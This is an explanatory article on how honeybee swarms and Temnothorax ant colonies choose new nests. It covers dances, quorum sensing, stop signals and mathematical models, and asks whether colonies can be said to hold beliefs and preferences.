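# Collective decision-making in honeybee swarms and ant colonies, and whether colonies have beliefs and preferences

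## House-hunting colonies and what attributing a belief or a preference means

Honeybees and some ants choose their homes collectively. When a colony needs a new nest, a minority of its workers search for cavities, inspect them and recruit nestmates to the better ones. Within hours or days the whole colony moves into one cavity. No insect directs the process. Biologists have studied it most closely in the honeybee *Apis mellifera* and in small ants of the genus *Temnothorax*. They often describe the result in psychological terms, saying that the swarm "decided" or that the colony "prefers" a dark nest. Whether such sentences are ever literally true is partly a philosophical question.

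A swarm usually waits on a tree branch, packed around its queen, while workers called scouts search for and inspect cavities where it could nest. *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees* (Seeley and Buhrman, 1999) describes one such search, which the two biologists filmed in Ithaca, New York, in July 1997. They had tagged all 3,649 workers and settled them on an upright screen instead of a branch, so that a camera could record every waggle dance, which a returning bee uses to signal the direction and distance of a site. The scouts reported eleven sites, lettered A to K in order of discovery. Site A led clearly for the first two hours. Its support then faded, and by the end of the first day B had thirteen dancers and G had nine. The next morning G gained dancers and B lost them, until rain stopped the dancing. On the third morning every dancer advertised G, and just before noon the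 swarm flew off in that direction.

It is hard to identify what held the swarm's apparent preference for G over B. Only 149 of the bees danced, and 113 of those danced for just one site. By Seeley and Buhrman's counts, about 64 bees, fewer than 2% of the swarm, danced in the last hour before take-off. Some scouts may have seen more sites than they advertised, since a record of dances omits any visit that a bee made without dancing afterwards. But most of the swarm had probably seen none. Martin Lindauer, the German zoologist who discovered the house-hunting dances, found that all but a few hundred bees sit quietly in the cluster until it is time to fly (*Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, American Scientist, 2006).

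### Why colonies move, and what a bad choice costs

A honeybee colony reproduces by dividing. In late spring or early summer, the old queen and several thousand workers leave the crowded hive as a swarm, while the remaining workers stay in the old nest with a daughter queen. Seeley and Buhrman estimate that about half the workers leave. *Honeybee House Hunting*, Seeley's account for general readers in Northern Woodlands, gives the share as two-thirds, or about ten thousand bees. Several hundred of the oldest bees in the swarm become scouts, which search about thirty square miles and typically find a dozen or more possible nest cavities.

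The choice of cavity matters most in winter. Honeybees stay active in the cold, pressing together into a ball about the size of a football and shivering, which burns honey and keeps the centre at about 35°C. A colony needs 40 to 60 pounds of honey to get through the season, and if its cavity is too small to hold that much, or lets in cold wind, the colony dies before spring. *Life-history traits of wild honey bee colonies living in forests around Ithaca* (Seeley, 2017) reports that 23% of first-year colonies survive the winter, against 84% of established ones. Survival that low leaves a new colony little margin for a bad cavity. Bad cavities cannot explain the whole gap, though, since a first-year colony also has to build its combs and fill them in one summer.

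A swarm's move fails sooner if its scouts are still divided. Lindauer once watched a swarm take off while its scouts still backed two sites, one 600 metres to the northwest and the other 800 metres to the southwest. The two groups seemed to pull the airborne swarm both ways. American Scientist reports several such take-offs, and each time the bees had to settle again and go on choosing. A swarm cannot simply split into two colonies because it has only one queen.

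*Temnothorax* colonies are tiny by comparison. The *T. rugatulus* colonies in *Symmetry breaking and pivotal individuals* had 50 to 200 workers. These Arizona ants live in cavities such as rock crevices. A related European species nests mostly in hollow acorns and sticks on the forest floor. Mitrus (2015), in *Emigration speed and the production of sexuals in colonies of the ant Temnothorax crassispinus*, counted 19 to 149 workers per nest. *Temnothorax* ants occupy existing cavities and can do little to enlarge them. Acorns and sticks also rot, so a colony may have to move several times in one season.

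Some colonies move without being forced to. *The influence of the few*, a study of *T. albipennis* from the Dorset coast of England, notes that colonies in a poor but intact nest will leave it for a better one. Mitrus offered new nests week after week to colonies whose own nests were intact, and none moved, even after fungus had begun to grow in some of the old nests. The two findings are compatible because Mitrus's new nests had the same design as the old ones and little advantage over them except cleanliness.

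An ant emigration begins with a few scouts. A scout that finds an acceptable cavity may lead a nestmate there in a tandem run, a slow form of recruitment with one leader and one follower. Once the number of ants at the site reaches a threshold called the quorum, scouts switch from choosing a site to moving the colony. They carry the passive majority, including the brood and queen, to the new site one at a time. Moving takes energy and time away from foraging, and it exposes the colony to predators. If the colony splits between two sites, the workers without the queen can no longer contribute to its growth.

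Ant colonies can reunite after a split, however. In *Symmetry breaking and pivotal individuals*, researchers divided sixteen colonies evenly between two nests, four times each, and the colonies reunited within fifteen hours in 36 of the 64 trials. Reunion was just as frequent in the half of the trials where the nests were identical and the queen was absent as in the other half.

### Belief-like and preference-like states

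Suppose a squirrel buries a hazelnut under an oak, and a jay steals the nut while the squirrel is away. The squirrel comes back and digs under the oak. Something in the squirrel has kept a record of where the nut was, and that record guides the digging even though it is out of date. A belief-like state is one that, like this record, is meant to fit the world, can be wrong, and guides behaviour.

If the same squirrel is offered a hazelnut and an acorn, it takes the hazelnut, whether that is on the left or the right, and it will climb further for a hazelnut than for an acorn. A preference-like state ranks outcomes in this way and steers behaviour towards those ranked higher. If there are no hazelnuts, the preference is unsatisfied but not mistaken. Philosophers call this difference between beliefs and preferences one of "direction of fit". A belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken,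 whereas an unsatisfied preference gives whoever has it a reason to change the world.

A simple reflex satisfies neither definition. The knee-jerk reflex involves no record that could be out of date and no ranking. The squirrel's record of the nut can combine with different rankings, so the squirrel digs when it is hungry and leaves the nut when it is full. That flexibility is much of the reason for crediting the animal with beliefs and preferences.

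Neither definition mentions language or consciousness. The squirrel's digging makes sense even though the squirrel has no language. Some philosophers require more. Donald Davidson argued that only a creature with language can have beliefs, because a believer must understand that it could be mistaken, and that understanding comes from communicating with others. John Searle held that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

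If Davidson is right, bees, ants and colonies all lack beliefs, and no observation of a swarm could show otherwise. He may be right about belief in the full human sense. But experiments can still examine whether anything in a swarm plays the role that the squirrel's record plays in the squirrel. The suffix "-like" marks the more modest claim that something does.

### Four answers

If "the swarm preferred G to B" reports a preference-like state, there are four views of where the state is to be found.

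The belief or preference may belong only to individual insects. On this view, each scout that danced for G had found something good there, and attributing a belief or preference to the swarm is a useful figure of speech but strictly false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this treatment of groups "instrumentalism". Searle's views support a similar conclusion, since he holds that beliefs and intentions exist only in individual brains. But he accepts that an individual can have an intention of the form "we intend", and he suggests that other species share this capacity.

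Some of the ant evidence fits this answer well. In the nine *Symmetry breaking* reunions between nests of unequal quality, the first ant to start carrying did 64% of the carrying on average. When one ant does most of the work, the colony may have no preference beyond hers. But these ants had an easy task, with only two nests, about four centimetres apart. The sites reported to the Ithaca swarm were 1.7 kilometres away on average, and no bee there had a comparable share in the outcome.

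The summative reading treats the sentence about the swarm as true, but as a claim about its members. In the simplest version, a group believes or prefers something if and only if all or most of its members do. The Ithaca swarm falls far short of that, since only 64 of its 3,649 bees danced in the last hour. A defender could count only the scouts, but 64 is still fewer than half of the 149 bees that danced at some point. Counting only the bees still dancing at the end gives unanimity, but the defender would then need a reason for drawing the line there other than that it gives the right result.

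A more demanding version adds that the members must know that most of them agree. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued that even this is not enough for human groups. Two office committees could have the same members, with one in charge of the dress code and the other of the telephones. Every member might think spandex unsuitable for the office, and they might all know it, yet only the dress-code committee would have a view on spandex. The requirement that members know most of them agree is even harder for bees to meet, because neither Lindauer nor Seeley's team ever saw scouts polling one another.

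Gilbert also thinks the summative reading is too strict. Politicians who privately oppose a ban may vote for it under pressure from their constituents, and it is then natural to say the group favours the ban although no member does. Cases like this support a third answer, that the state belongs to the colony in its own right. Philosophers call a group an agent when the group itself meets the conditions for having beliefs and preferences and acting on them. Its members need not share its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a case in which the United States pays for a graduate student's rocket research in order to win the space race, while the student cares only about a career and a mortgage.

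One argument for taking group attitudes literally is that we hold companies responsible for what they do, which seems to presuppose that companies have intentions. This argument does not extend to insects, because nobody holds a swarm responsible for anything. A second argument, which does extend to insects, is that talk of what a group wants often predicts what the group will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such success as some evidence of truth, while conceding that false theories sometimes predict well too. Searle, however, objects to positing an additional mind whenever individuals act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two leading accounts of joint action among humans. Gilbert holds that shared activity starts only when each person openly expresses a readiness to be jointly committed, and the philosopher Michael Bratman requires each to intend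 that their plans fit together. There is little reason to credit a bee with either, so a colony's attitudes would need some other foundation.

Biologists call a colony a "superorganism" when it is so integrated that it counts as an organism itself, but this does not settle whether it has beliefs or preferences. An oak is an organism too, and few people infer that oaks have beliefs. The idea that a colony is an organism goes back to the American entomologist Wheeler, who called it "a true organism and not merely the analogue of the person" in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911). His case rested largely on reproduction and the division of labour, with the queen in the role of the germ cells and the workers in that of the body. The word "superorganism" is not in that essay. According to Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Herbert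 Spencer had applied it to human societies in 1885, and Wheeler took it up for insects only in 1928.

Perhaps neither the insects nor the colony have beliefs or preferences. On this view, a scout responds to a cavity, dances, slows down and stops, and once these responses are known, a preference would explain nothing more. Seeley and Buhrman found a pattern that gives this view some support. Of the twenty bees in the Ithaca swarm that danced most persistently for one site within a day, seventeen tended to make their dances shorter over time, including bees dancing for G. Seeley and Buhrman suspect an internal process that makes every scout lose interest eventually, however good her site. If so, a bee can stop advertising the best site without having found a better one, and the length of a dance is at most a rough guide to what she prefers. She may still have a preference, just as a person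 may tire of recommending a restaurant and still like it best.

These answers may differ for beliefs and preferences. Scouts might have belief-like states about particular cavities while only the colony ranks one cavity above another.

Whether a colony has beliefs and preferences is a separate question from whether it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be a colony. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France and still prefers tea to coffee, so having an attitude is different from undergoing an experience. A swarm could rank nest sites without feeling anything, and individual bees might feel something even if swarms have no attitudes. Searle would reject this separation, and anyone who follows him can argue that colonies lack beliefs because they lack consciousness. For everyone else, experiments on nest choice are evidence about attitudes,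 because they measure how colonies respond when the available sites change, but they provide no comparable test for experience.

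## How scout bees report, recruit and reach a quorum

At 9:28 on 14 July 2002, a scout from a swarm on Appledore Island, off Maine, found a plywood nest box near the shore. The first dance for the box came almost two hours later, at 11:17. By 12:10 about twenty bees were at the box, and some scouts back at the swarm had started piping, a vibration that prompts other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The swarm lifted off at 14:03. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, followed four swarms in this way, counting the bees at the nest boxes every five minutes and recording the piping with microphones inside the swarm.

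Rangel et al. (2010) found that scouts sometimes search for cavities while the colony is still in its old hive, and that these scouts are the only workers that pipe before the swarm leaves.

### What a dance reports

Until the 1950s biologists knew the waggle dance only as a way of reporting food. Lindauer was watching a swarm outside the Zoological Institute in Munich when he noticed dancers that carried neither nectar nor pollen. He marked each new dancer with a dot of paint and noted the place her dance indicated. At first the dances indicated many places, but by the end they indicated only one. Sometimes he managed to run beneath a swarm all the way to its new home, which was always a cavity at the spot indicated by the final dances, according to American Scientist.

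Lindauer also offered a swarm two hives of equal size, one sheltered by brush (described in Seeley and Buhrman 2001). Twenty to thirty scouts visited the sheltered hive and danced vigorously, while only three visited the exposed hive, and they danced sluggishly. Lindauer then moved the brush to the other hive. The few bees there began to dance vigorously, and the bees from the first hive stopped dancing. The dances therefore depended on the state of the hive, and scouts noticed when it changed.

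Seeley and Buhrman measured the effect by filming dances for a 40-litre nest box and a 15-litre one, side by side on the same swarm. Halfway through they swapped the sizes of the two boxes, so that neither the direction of a box nor the particular scouts visiting it could explain a difference. A dancing bee repeatedly runs forward while waggling her abdomen, then circles back to her starting point. In one swarm, dances for the larger box averaged 37.5 waggle runs and dances for the smaller box 14.2. The dances for the larger box lasted longer, 85 seconds against 46, and also contained more runs per second. Lively dancers made more runs per second because they circled back in little more than one second, while sluggish dancers took about two. The waggle run itself took about 0.6 seconds in both kinds of dance.

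Individual scouts vary widely around these averages. In July 2007, observers on Appledore marked 78 scouts at another pair of boxes, again of 40 and 15 litres, and filmed all their dances. Scouts from the larger box performed an average of 89 circuits each and scouts from the smaller box 29, but in both groups the standard deviation was bigger than the average. A fifth of the scouts from the larger box never danced. When the researchers drew one bee from each group at random, the bee from the larger box had danced more in 81% of the comparisons. When they drew six from each group and added up the circuits, the total for the larger box was higher every time.

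A single scout's dance is thus only a rough guide to the quality of her site, but half a dozen dances together are a good one. This affects where a swarm's ranking of sites might be found, because the ranking is accurate only when many dances count towards it, and nobody has observed a bee combining them.

### Recruits and fading dances

A bee that follows a dance flies to the advertised site, inspects it herself, and dances for it only if she finds it good enough. If a scout dances too strongly for a poor cavity, her mistake does not spread, because the bees she recruits tend to dance weakly for it or not at all.

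A scout who dances keeps returning to her site, and she dances less after each visit. American Scientist reports a loss of about 15 circuits per return. If a scout's first dance has 90 circuits, her later dances have 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15, for a total of 315. A scout who starts at 45 performs 45, 30 and 15, for a total of 90. The first scout therefore starts with twice as many circuits and performs 3.5 times as many overall. A scout who starts at 30 performs only 45 in total, a seventh as many as the first scout.

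If the first dance has $S$ circuits and each later dance has $d$ fewer, the total number of circuits is about $S^2/2d + S/2$, so doubling $S$ multiplies the total by somewhat less than four. American Scientist calls this relationship "nearly exponential", but it is closer to quadratic.

The 2007 observations gave a slightly steeper loss of 17.2 circuits per return. At that rate, the scouts that start at 90 and 45 circuits perform 282 and 83 in total, a ratio of 3.4. Real scouts seldom dance for as long as this example implies. Of the 51 marked bees that danced, 24 did so after only one return. Only the bee that discovered the larger box typically performed a first dance of about 90 circuits, while later visitors to that box averaged 39. Across all the marked scouts, the first dances favoured the larger box by about 2.5 to 1 and the total dancing by about 3 to 1, so the fading of the dances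 widened the gap, but by much less than in the worked example.

Sites also lose supporters as dances fade. A bee usually stops visiting a site soon after she stops dancing for it, and about 80% of the time she then gives up dancing altogether. A site maintains its number of scouts only if new ones arrive at least as fast as old ones leave. Uncommitted scouts are limited in number, so once a good site attracts most of them, the numbers at poorer sites fall. Scouts can also use stop signals to make bees stop dancing for rival sites.

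Seeley and Buhrman (1999) proposed that scouts stop dancing gradually because otherwise groups of persistent dancers could deadlock over two or more sites. Seeley's team later tested this idea with a computer model of a swarm, varying only how fast dances faded. When dances faded more slowly than in real swarms, scouts often reached a quorum at several sites and the decision failed. When dances faded faster, the swarm struggled to reach a quorum at any site and took longer to decide. A loss of 15 to 20 dance circuits per visit gave a good balance, and real bees lose about that many.

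### Choosing the best of five boxes

Appledore is almost treeless, so scouts there find few natural cavities and researchers can control most of a swarm's options. For their 2001 paper, Seeley and Buhrman tested five swarms of about 7,500 bees, giving each swarm a choice of five boxes, one of 40 litres and four of 15 litres. Seeley used a table of random numbers to choose the large box's position and did not tell the people counting the scouts where it was.

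The small, 15-litre boxes were evidently acceptable to a swarm that found nothing better. If they hadn't been, the test would have been too easy. In earlier trials, swarms preferred a 40-litre box to a 15-litre one, but when the researchers spoiled the large box by widening its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres, the swarms took the small one, in one case within an hour.

Four of the five swarms chose the large box. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time. Being found first did not give a box a decisive advantage. In the first trial, scouts found the large box last, nearly four hours after the first of the small ones, and the swarm still chose it. Scouts had recruited slowly to the small boxes, so these were still in contention but the swarm had not committed to any of them. Five trials are too few to show how reliable swarms are, though, because four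 successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%.

The swarm that chose wrongly had found the large box, but hardly any bee danced for it. The two scouts that discovered it had both returned without dancing, which is unusual. In 2007, 12 of the 14 bees that were first to reach a box danced after their first visit, compared with 35 of the 64 that came later. Discoverers' readiness to dance protects a swarm from overlooking a site when only one or two bees know of it. If those bees don't dance, no others are dancing for the site to make up for it.

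Seeley and Buhrman acknowledged that they called the 40-litre box better because swarms preferred it. A swarm could in principle rank sites consistently and still be wrong about which cavity would keep it alive. On cavity size, at least, swarms prefer what is good for them. Seeley later found that 74% of colonies survived the winter in 40-litre hives, compared with 28% in 15-litre hives.

### How scouts know when to stop choosing

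Seeley and Visscher compared two explanations of how scouts know when the swarm should leave. Scouts may wait until the dancers agree, or they may respond to a quorum of bees at the site itself. The first explanation fits the fact that the dances usually converge on one site before a swarm leaves, but divided take-offs are hard to reconcile with it. Lindauer saw two among 19 swarms, and one of the two swarms lost its queen in the air and never completed its move.

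The two explanations concern different places, so the researchers watched both. They put two nest boxes 250 metres from each swarm and fixed each box to a dark hut with a glass wall, through which an observer could count the bees inside. They filmed the dances at the swarm. They treated the start of piping as the sign that scouts had sensed a decision.

One swarm began piping twice in an afternoon, each time when 15 to 20 bees had gathered at one box, although its dances were split almost evenly between the boxes. Piping therefore did not require agreement among the dancers. Agreement was not enough to start it either. In the swarm of 14 July, almost every dance that day was for the same box, but piping did not begin until about twenty bees were there. It stopped when the number fell to about ten and resumed when the number recovered, and then this cycle repeated. Across the four swarms,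 piping began only when at least 10 to 15 bees were at a box.

A correlation like this leaves open whether the gathering causes the piping, so Seeley and Visscher delayed the gathering to see whether the swarm waited. They gave four swarms two trials each, one with a single nest box and one with five identical boxes placed close together. With five boxes, the scouts at the site spread out, so it took longer for enough of them to gather at any one box. All four swarms took off later in the five-box trial, on average 442 minutes after discovery, compared with 196 minutes with one box.

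The delay does not seem to be due to less dancing or scout traffic. In *Quorum Sensing During Nest-Site Selection by Honeybee Swarms*, a student presentation on the experiment, Scheiner and Polonus (2023) report that the dances were unanimous and equally frequent in both kinds of trial, and that more scouts in total came to the five boxes than to the single one. On those figures, the swarms with five boxes had at least as much support for the site and as much agreement, but too few bees in any one box.

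Nobody knows how a scout detects the quorum. She might see the other bees, since enough light comes in near the entrance, or smell them. She might also feel them, because scouts at a popular site often run about buzzing their wings and butting one another. The bees present are only a small share of those visiting the site, because each scout spends most of her time back at the swarm. When 15 bees are visible at a box, about 150 are visiting it.

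A quorum is more practical than waiting for agreement. To detect agreement, a scout would have to move around the swarm sampling dances, and one persistent dancer for a bad site could delay the whole swarm. A quorum requires only that enough bees have independently found the site worth visiting. In the computer model by Seeley's team, a small quorum produced fast but often inaccurate choices, and a large one produced slower, better choices. The team judged 15 to 20 bees a good compromise, close to the 10 to 20 at which real scouts start to pipe. That fits the idea that natural selection set the number, although the best number depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a poor cavity.

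### From piping to flight

A scout that has met a quorum starts piping on her next return to the swarm, according to *Moving without a purpose*, an experimental study of how swarms find their way in flight. She hurries through the cluster, stopping about once a second to press her thorax to another bee and vibrate it with her wing muscles. Each pipe lasts about 0.8 seconds at roughly 200 hertz and sounds like a racing engine. The bees she pipes to shiver until their flight muscles reach the 33 to 35°C they need to fly.

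Piping does not commit the swarm irrevocably. One of the 2002 swarms stopped piping when thunderclouds darkened the sky, even though many scouts were still at the box, and started again when the sky brightened. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, and dances for other sites tend to die out during that time.

That extra hour is valuable because a swarm whose scouts still disagree at takeoff may not reach a new home. Seeley and Visscher watched one swarm take off after twenty minutes in which its scouts had performed 2,824 waggle runs (almost 89%) for one box and 360 for the other. The swarm split around a building, and the larger part moved about 40 metres towards the favoured box before stopping. The bees then settled again. About an hour after the first attempt, they took off with nearly all the dances for one box and reached it.

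The order of these events weakens the version of the summative reading that counts only the bees still dancing at the end. Scouts generally start piping, which prepares the swarm for flight, before those dancers agree. They pipe in response to a crowd at their own site, and they need not know what the other sites are like or even that other sites exist.

### Copying where to look and judging alone

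In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that seems to explain how a swarm can decide reliably when it has many unreliable scouts. Suppose an odd number of jurors, at least three, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability $p$ of being right, greater than one half but less than one, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If $p$ is 0.6, a majority of three jurors is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

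A swarm meets few of these conditions. Its scouts may have a dozen sites to choose from, and each scout usually reports on one site instead of voting between two. Some bees dance much longer than others, so their influence is unequal. The move begins when one site reaches its quorum, which does not require a majority. Most importantly, the scouts are not independent, because dances determine where many of them look.

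List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, built a computer model to find out how much this dependence matters. It has 200 scouts and five sites, with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. At each step, a bee that is not dancing may find a site and start to dance for it. Her probability of doing so for site $j$ is

$$p_{j,t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_j + \lambda f_{j,t}$$

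Here $\pi_j$ is the probability of finding the site unaided, which is 5% for every site, and $f_{j,t}$ is the fraction of scouts now dancing for it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that bees give to one another's dances when they decide where to look. When a bee reaches a site, she judges it for herself and dances for a time proportional to the quality she perceives. Her perception includes a random error, and List and colleagues could also vary its size.

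They ran each version 250 times and applied two tests. A site had a simple lead if it ended with more dancers than any other. It had a clear win if, at the end, more than 20% of all scouts were dancing and the site had more than twice as many dancers as the runner-up. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the best site passed each test.

| Weight on others' dances (λ) | Accurate scouts: simple lead | Accurate scouts: clear win | Error-prone scouts: simple lead | Error-prone scouts: clear win |
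|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 98.4 | 94.8 | 79.6 |
| 0.5 | 90.4 | 41.6 | 88.0 | 37.6 |
| 0.2 | 70.4 | 4.4 | 76.0 | 2.8 |

An accurate scout in this table typically misjudges a site by about a fifth, and an error-prone one by a factor of nearly three. When scouts relied heavily on copying each other to decide where to look, even error-prone scouts usually got the swarm to the best site. (Their slightly better result for a simple lead in the bottom row could be due to chance.) With little copying, most runs ended without a clear winner, and at most five of the 250 runs ended with a clear win for the wrong site. But when a simple lead was enough, accurate scouts who copied little backed an inferior site about a quarter of the time.

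Equations show why copying has this effect. In *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms*, T. Galla simplified the model so that it could be solved on paper, and March-Pons, Ferrero and Miguel (2024) analysed that version further in *Consensus formation and relative stimulus perception in quality-sensitive, interdependent agent systems*. When $\lambda$ is 0, the number of dancers for each site is proportional to the site's quality times the chance of finding it. With the qualities that List and colleagues used, the best site would average 37 dancers and the second best 33. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.8 gives about 147 and 19. The ratio of the two sites' qualities is still only 10 to 9, but each dance now recruits more bees that dance in turn, and bees dance a little longer for the best site each time.

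A swarm can choose badly, however, if its bees copy each other about a site's quality. List and colleagues simulated swarms in which some bees joined a dance without judging the site, so how long they danced did not depend on its quality. When every bee did this, the swarm could still agree, but on whichever site happened to get ahead early. In the run they illustrate, support quickly built up for the second-worst site. Economists call this an informational cascade, as when a restaurant fills up because passers-by see people inside. The best site won consistently only if enough bees judged for themselves.

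Copying other bees about where to look is also useful only up to a point. If $\lambda$ is 1, bees visit only sites that other bees are already dancing for, and since no bee is dancing at the start, none ever starts dancing.

Real scouts come close to the mixture that works in the model. In the 2007 observations, the bees that arrived after a box's discovery had probably followed dances to it. They still danced more for the large box (39 circuits on their first return) than for the small one (14). But they danced less than the discoverers of the same boxes, so a scout's report depends on how she came to the site as well as on what she found there. The model leaves out this effect, and it counts dancers at the swarm, whereas real scouts respond to the number of bees at the site.

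March-Pons and colleagues found that the modelled swarm follows Weber's law, a pattern also seen in human and animal perception. The smallest difference in quality that the swarm can detect grows in proportion to the average quality of the sites. If it can just distinguish a site of quality 10 from one of quality 9, it needs a gap of about 2 to distinguish sites of quality around 20. When two sites are equally good and equally easy to find, the equations predict a deadlock, with the same number of dancers for each. Seeley's team gave real swarms almost the same choice, between two identical, excellent boxes 250 metres from the swarm in different directions. The swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both boxes.

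## How stop signals settle a swarm's choice

Besides dancing for her own site, a scout can interrupt bees dancing for other sites with a stop signal, a brief vibration that she usually gives while butting her head against the dancer. List and colleagues' model doesn't include this signal, and it deadlocks when two sites are equal. Models that include the signal can escape the deadlock, and they also suggest how a swarm might wait for a better site when all the sites it has found are poor.

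Biologists already knew the stop signal from foraging. A forager that survives an attack at a food source returns to the hive and signals to bees dancing for that source, so fewer recruits go there. One signal makes a dancer pause but seldom ends her dance. The effect builds up over many signals, according to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* (2021).

In a 2012 study, Seeley's team looked for the same signal on five swarms. They filmed 40 dancers at close range on two of the swarms, and 23 of them received 109 stop signals from 40 different bees. A signaller typically followed a dancer for about three circuits before lunging at her. The dancers stopped dancing on average 36 seconds after the signals began. Seventeen of the 23 then walked quietly over the cluster, three started piping and three flew off.

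On the other three swarms, the team recorded 525 signals during 109 dances, and the signals were concentrated near the ends of the dances. This was true even of long dances, which suggests that the signals helped to end them. If dancers had simply become more likely both to receive signals and to stop as time went on, long dances would have had many signals around the middle. Timing is still weaker evidence of causation than stopping dances with artificial signals would be.

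### Pink scouts and yellow scouts

To find out which dancers the scouts were interrupting, the team took two more swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural cavities and gave each a choice of two identical nest boxes. Observers dabbed pink paint on scouts at one box and yellow on scouts at the other. At the swarm, the researchers filmed the dances and followed one dancer at a time with a microphone. Whenever they heard a stop signal, they noted which bee had lunged at the dancer. They could identify her 98% of the time, and about 95% of the signals came from a painted bee.

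While the choice was still open, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the other box and only 24 from scouts marked at their own. Chance meetings would not produce such a large difference, given how many scouts of each colour the observers had marked by the time of each dance. A few persistent bees might have produced it, so the team also counted how many bees signalled. At least 46 signalled to dancers for the other box and at least 14 to dancers for their own, a weaker bias but still far beyond chance. Biologists call this pattern cross-inhibition because each site's supporters suppress those of its rival.

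The bias disappeared once piping began. Dancers then received 185 signals from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own, about what chance meetings would produce. Stopping every dance at this stage probably helps ensure that the scouts are on the cluster when the swarm leaves.

If scouts use the signal mainly against rivals, they should use it less when there is no rival. The team gave two further swarms only one box. Before piping began, 26% of the dancers in those swarms received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. After piping began, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two. Cross-inhibition predicts the large difference before piping. But a quarter of the dancers received signals even without a second box, so rivalry between boxes cannot explain every stop signal.

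Nobody knows how a scout recognises a dance for another site. She might read the location from the dance or smell where the dancer has been. She probably does not rely on the paint, because scouts in the first five swarms had none and signalled anyway. Unlike a forager, who stops dances for the place she has just come from, a scout in an undecided swarm mostly stops dances for sites other than her own.

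### Equations for changing sides

Seeley's team turned these behaviours into equations, which Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed in detail. Let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the fractions of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let $y_U = 1 - y_A - y_B$ be the fraction committed to neither. Leaving out random noise, the equations are

$$\frac{dy_A}{dt} = \gamma_A y_U - \alpha_A y_A + \rho_A y_A y_U - \sigma y_A y_B$$

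$$\frac{dy_B}{dt} = \gamma_B y_U - \alpha_B y_B + \rho_B y_B y_U - \sigma y_A y_B$$

Each term stands for something bees do. Uncommitted scouts find site A by themselves and start to dance for it at a rate $\gamma_A$, which gives the term $\gamma_A y_U$. Scouts committed to A spontaneously lose interest at a rate $\alpha_A$. Dances for A recruit uncommitted scouts at a rate $\rho_A$, and this term contains the product $y_A y_U$ because recruitment requires a dancer to meet an uncommitted scout.

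The last term represents the stop signal. Scouts for B meet dancers for A and make some of them stop, at a rate that depends on $\sigma$ and on the size of both groups. The stopped dancers become uncommitted, and either side can then recruit them.

That return to the uncommitted pool is an important assumption with little evidence behind it. Most of the filmed dancers walked quietly over the cluster after they stopped, which fits the assumption but does not show that they later followed other dances. Bees whose dances fade usually give up dancing altogether. If stopped dancers do the same, stop signals remove bees from the contest instead of returning them to the uncommitted pool.

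### How a tie breaks

Suppose that the two sites are equally good, with value $v$. Pais and colleagues set $\gamma = \rho = v$ and $\alpha = 1/v$, so that scouts find and advertise a better site at a higher rate and abandon it more slowly. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which A's lead changes:

$$\frac{d(y_A - y_B)}{dt} = (\rho y_U - \alpha)(y_A - y_B)$$

The stop-signal terms have cancelled because each site loses scouts to stop signals at the same rate, $\sigma y_A y_B$, even if A has many more supporters than B. Stop signals therefore help the leading site only indirectly, by enlarging the pool of uncommitted scouts, from which the site with more dancers recruits more bees. The lead grows whenever $\rho y_U > \alpha$, that is, when the uncommitted fraction is above $1/v^2$.

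The next step is to find how much stop signalling keeps the pool that large during a tie. At the critical point $y_U = \alpha/\rho$, so recruitment exactly replaces the scouts that lose interest. The numbers hold steady only if discovery also replaces the scouts that stop signals remove, which requires $\gamma y_U = \sigma y_A^2$. In a tie, $y_A = (1 - y_U)/2$. Substituting gives the critical strength of stop signalling:

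$$\sigma^* = \frac{4\alpha\gamma\rho}{(\rho-\alpha)^2} = \frac{4v^3}{(v^2-1)^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is below this value, any lead eventually dies away and the two sites end up with equal support. If $\sigma$ is above it, the tie is unstable, and a small chance lead for either site grows until that site dominates.

| Value of both sites ($v$) | Uncommitted scouts needed for a lead to grow | Critical stop signalling ($\sigma^*$) |
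|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 8.64 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.56 |
| 3 | 11% | 1.69 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.87 |

Ties between good sites break more easily because scouts recruit strongly for them and seldom abandon them, so even a small pool of uncommitted bees lets the leading site pull ahead. The formula holds only when $v$ is greater than 1. At or below 1, a lead could grow only if there were more uncommitted scouts than the swarm has scouts in total, so no amount of stop signalling can break the tie. The scale for $v$ is arbitrary, and nobody has worked out its value for a 40-litre box.

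The equations also assume that the swarm is very large and that every scout is equally likely to meet every other. In *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) built a related model in which each agent responds only to particular neighbours. Ties break in the same way in this model once agents give enough weight to one another's opinions, provided that every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents. But these agents hold opinions of varying strength and give no stop signals, so the result supports the general pattern more than it supports the bee equations.

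### Waiting when both sites are poor

A fixed amount of stop signalling can leave a swarm split between two equally poor sites but make it choose between two equally good ones. If $\sigma = 2$ and both sites have a value of 2, the signalling is below the critical level of 3.56, and the swarm settles with about 41% of its scouts committed to each site and 19% uncommitted. The uncommitted scouts can still discover a better site. If both sites have a value of 5, the same signalling is well above the critical level of 0.87, and the swarm ends with about 84% of its scouts committed to one site and 12% to the other.

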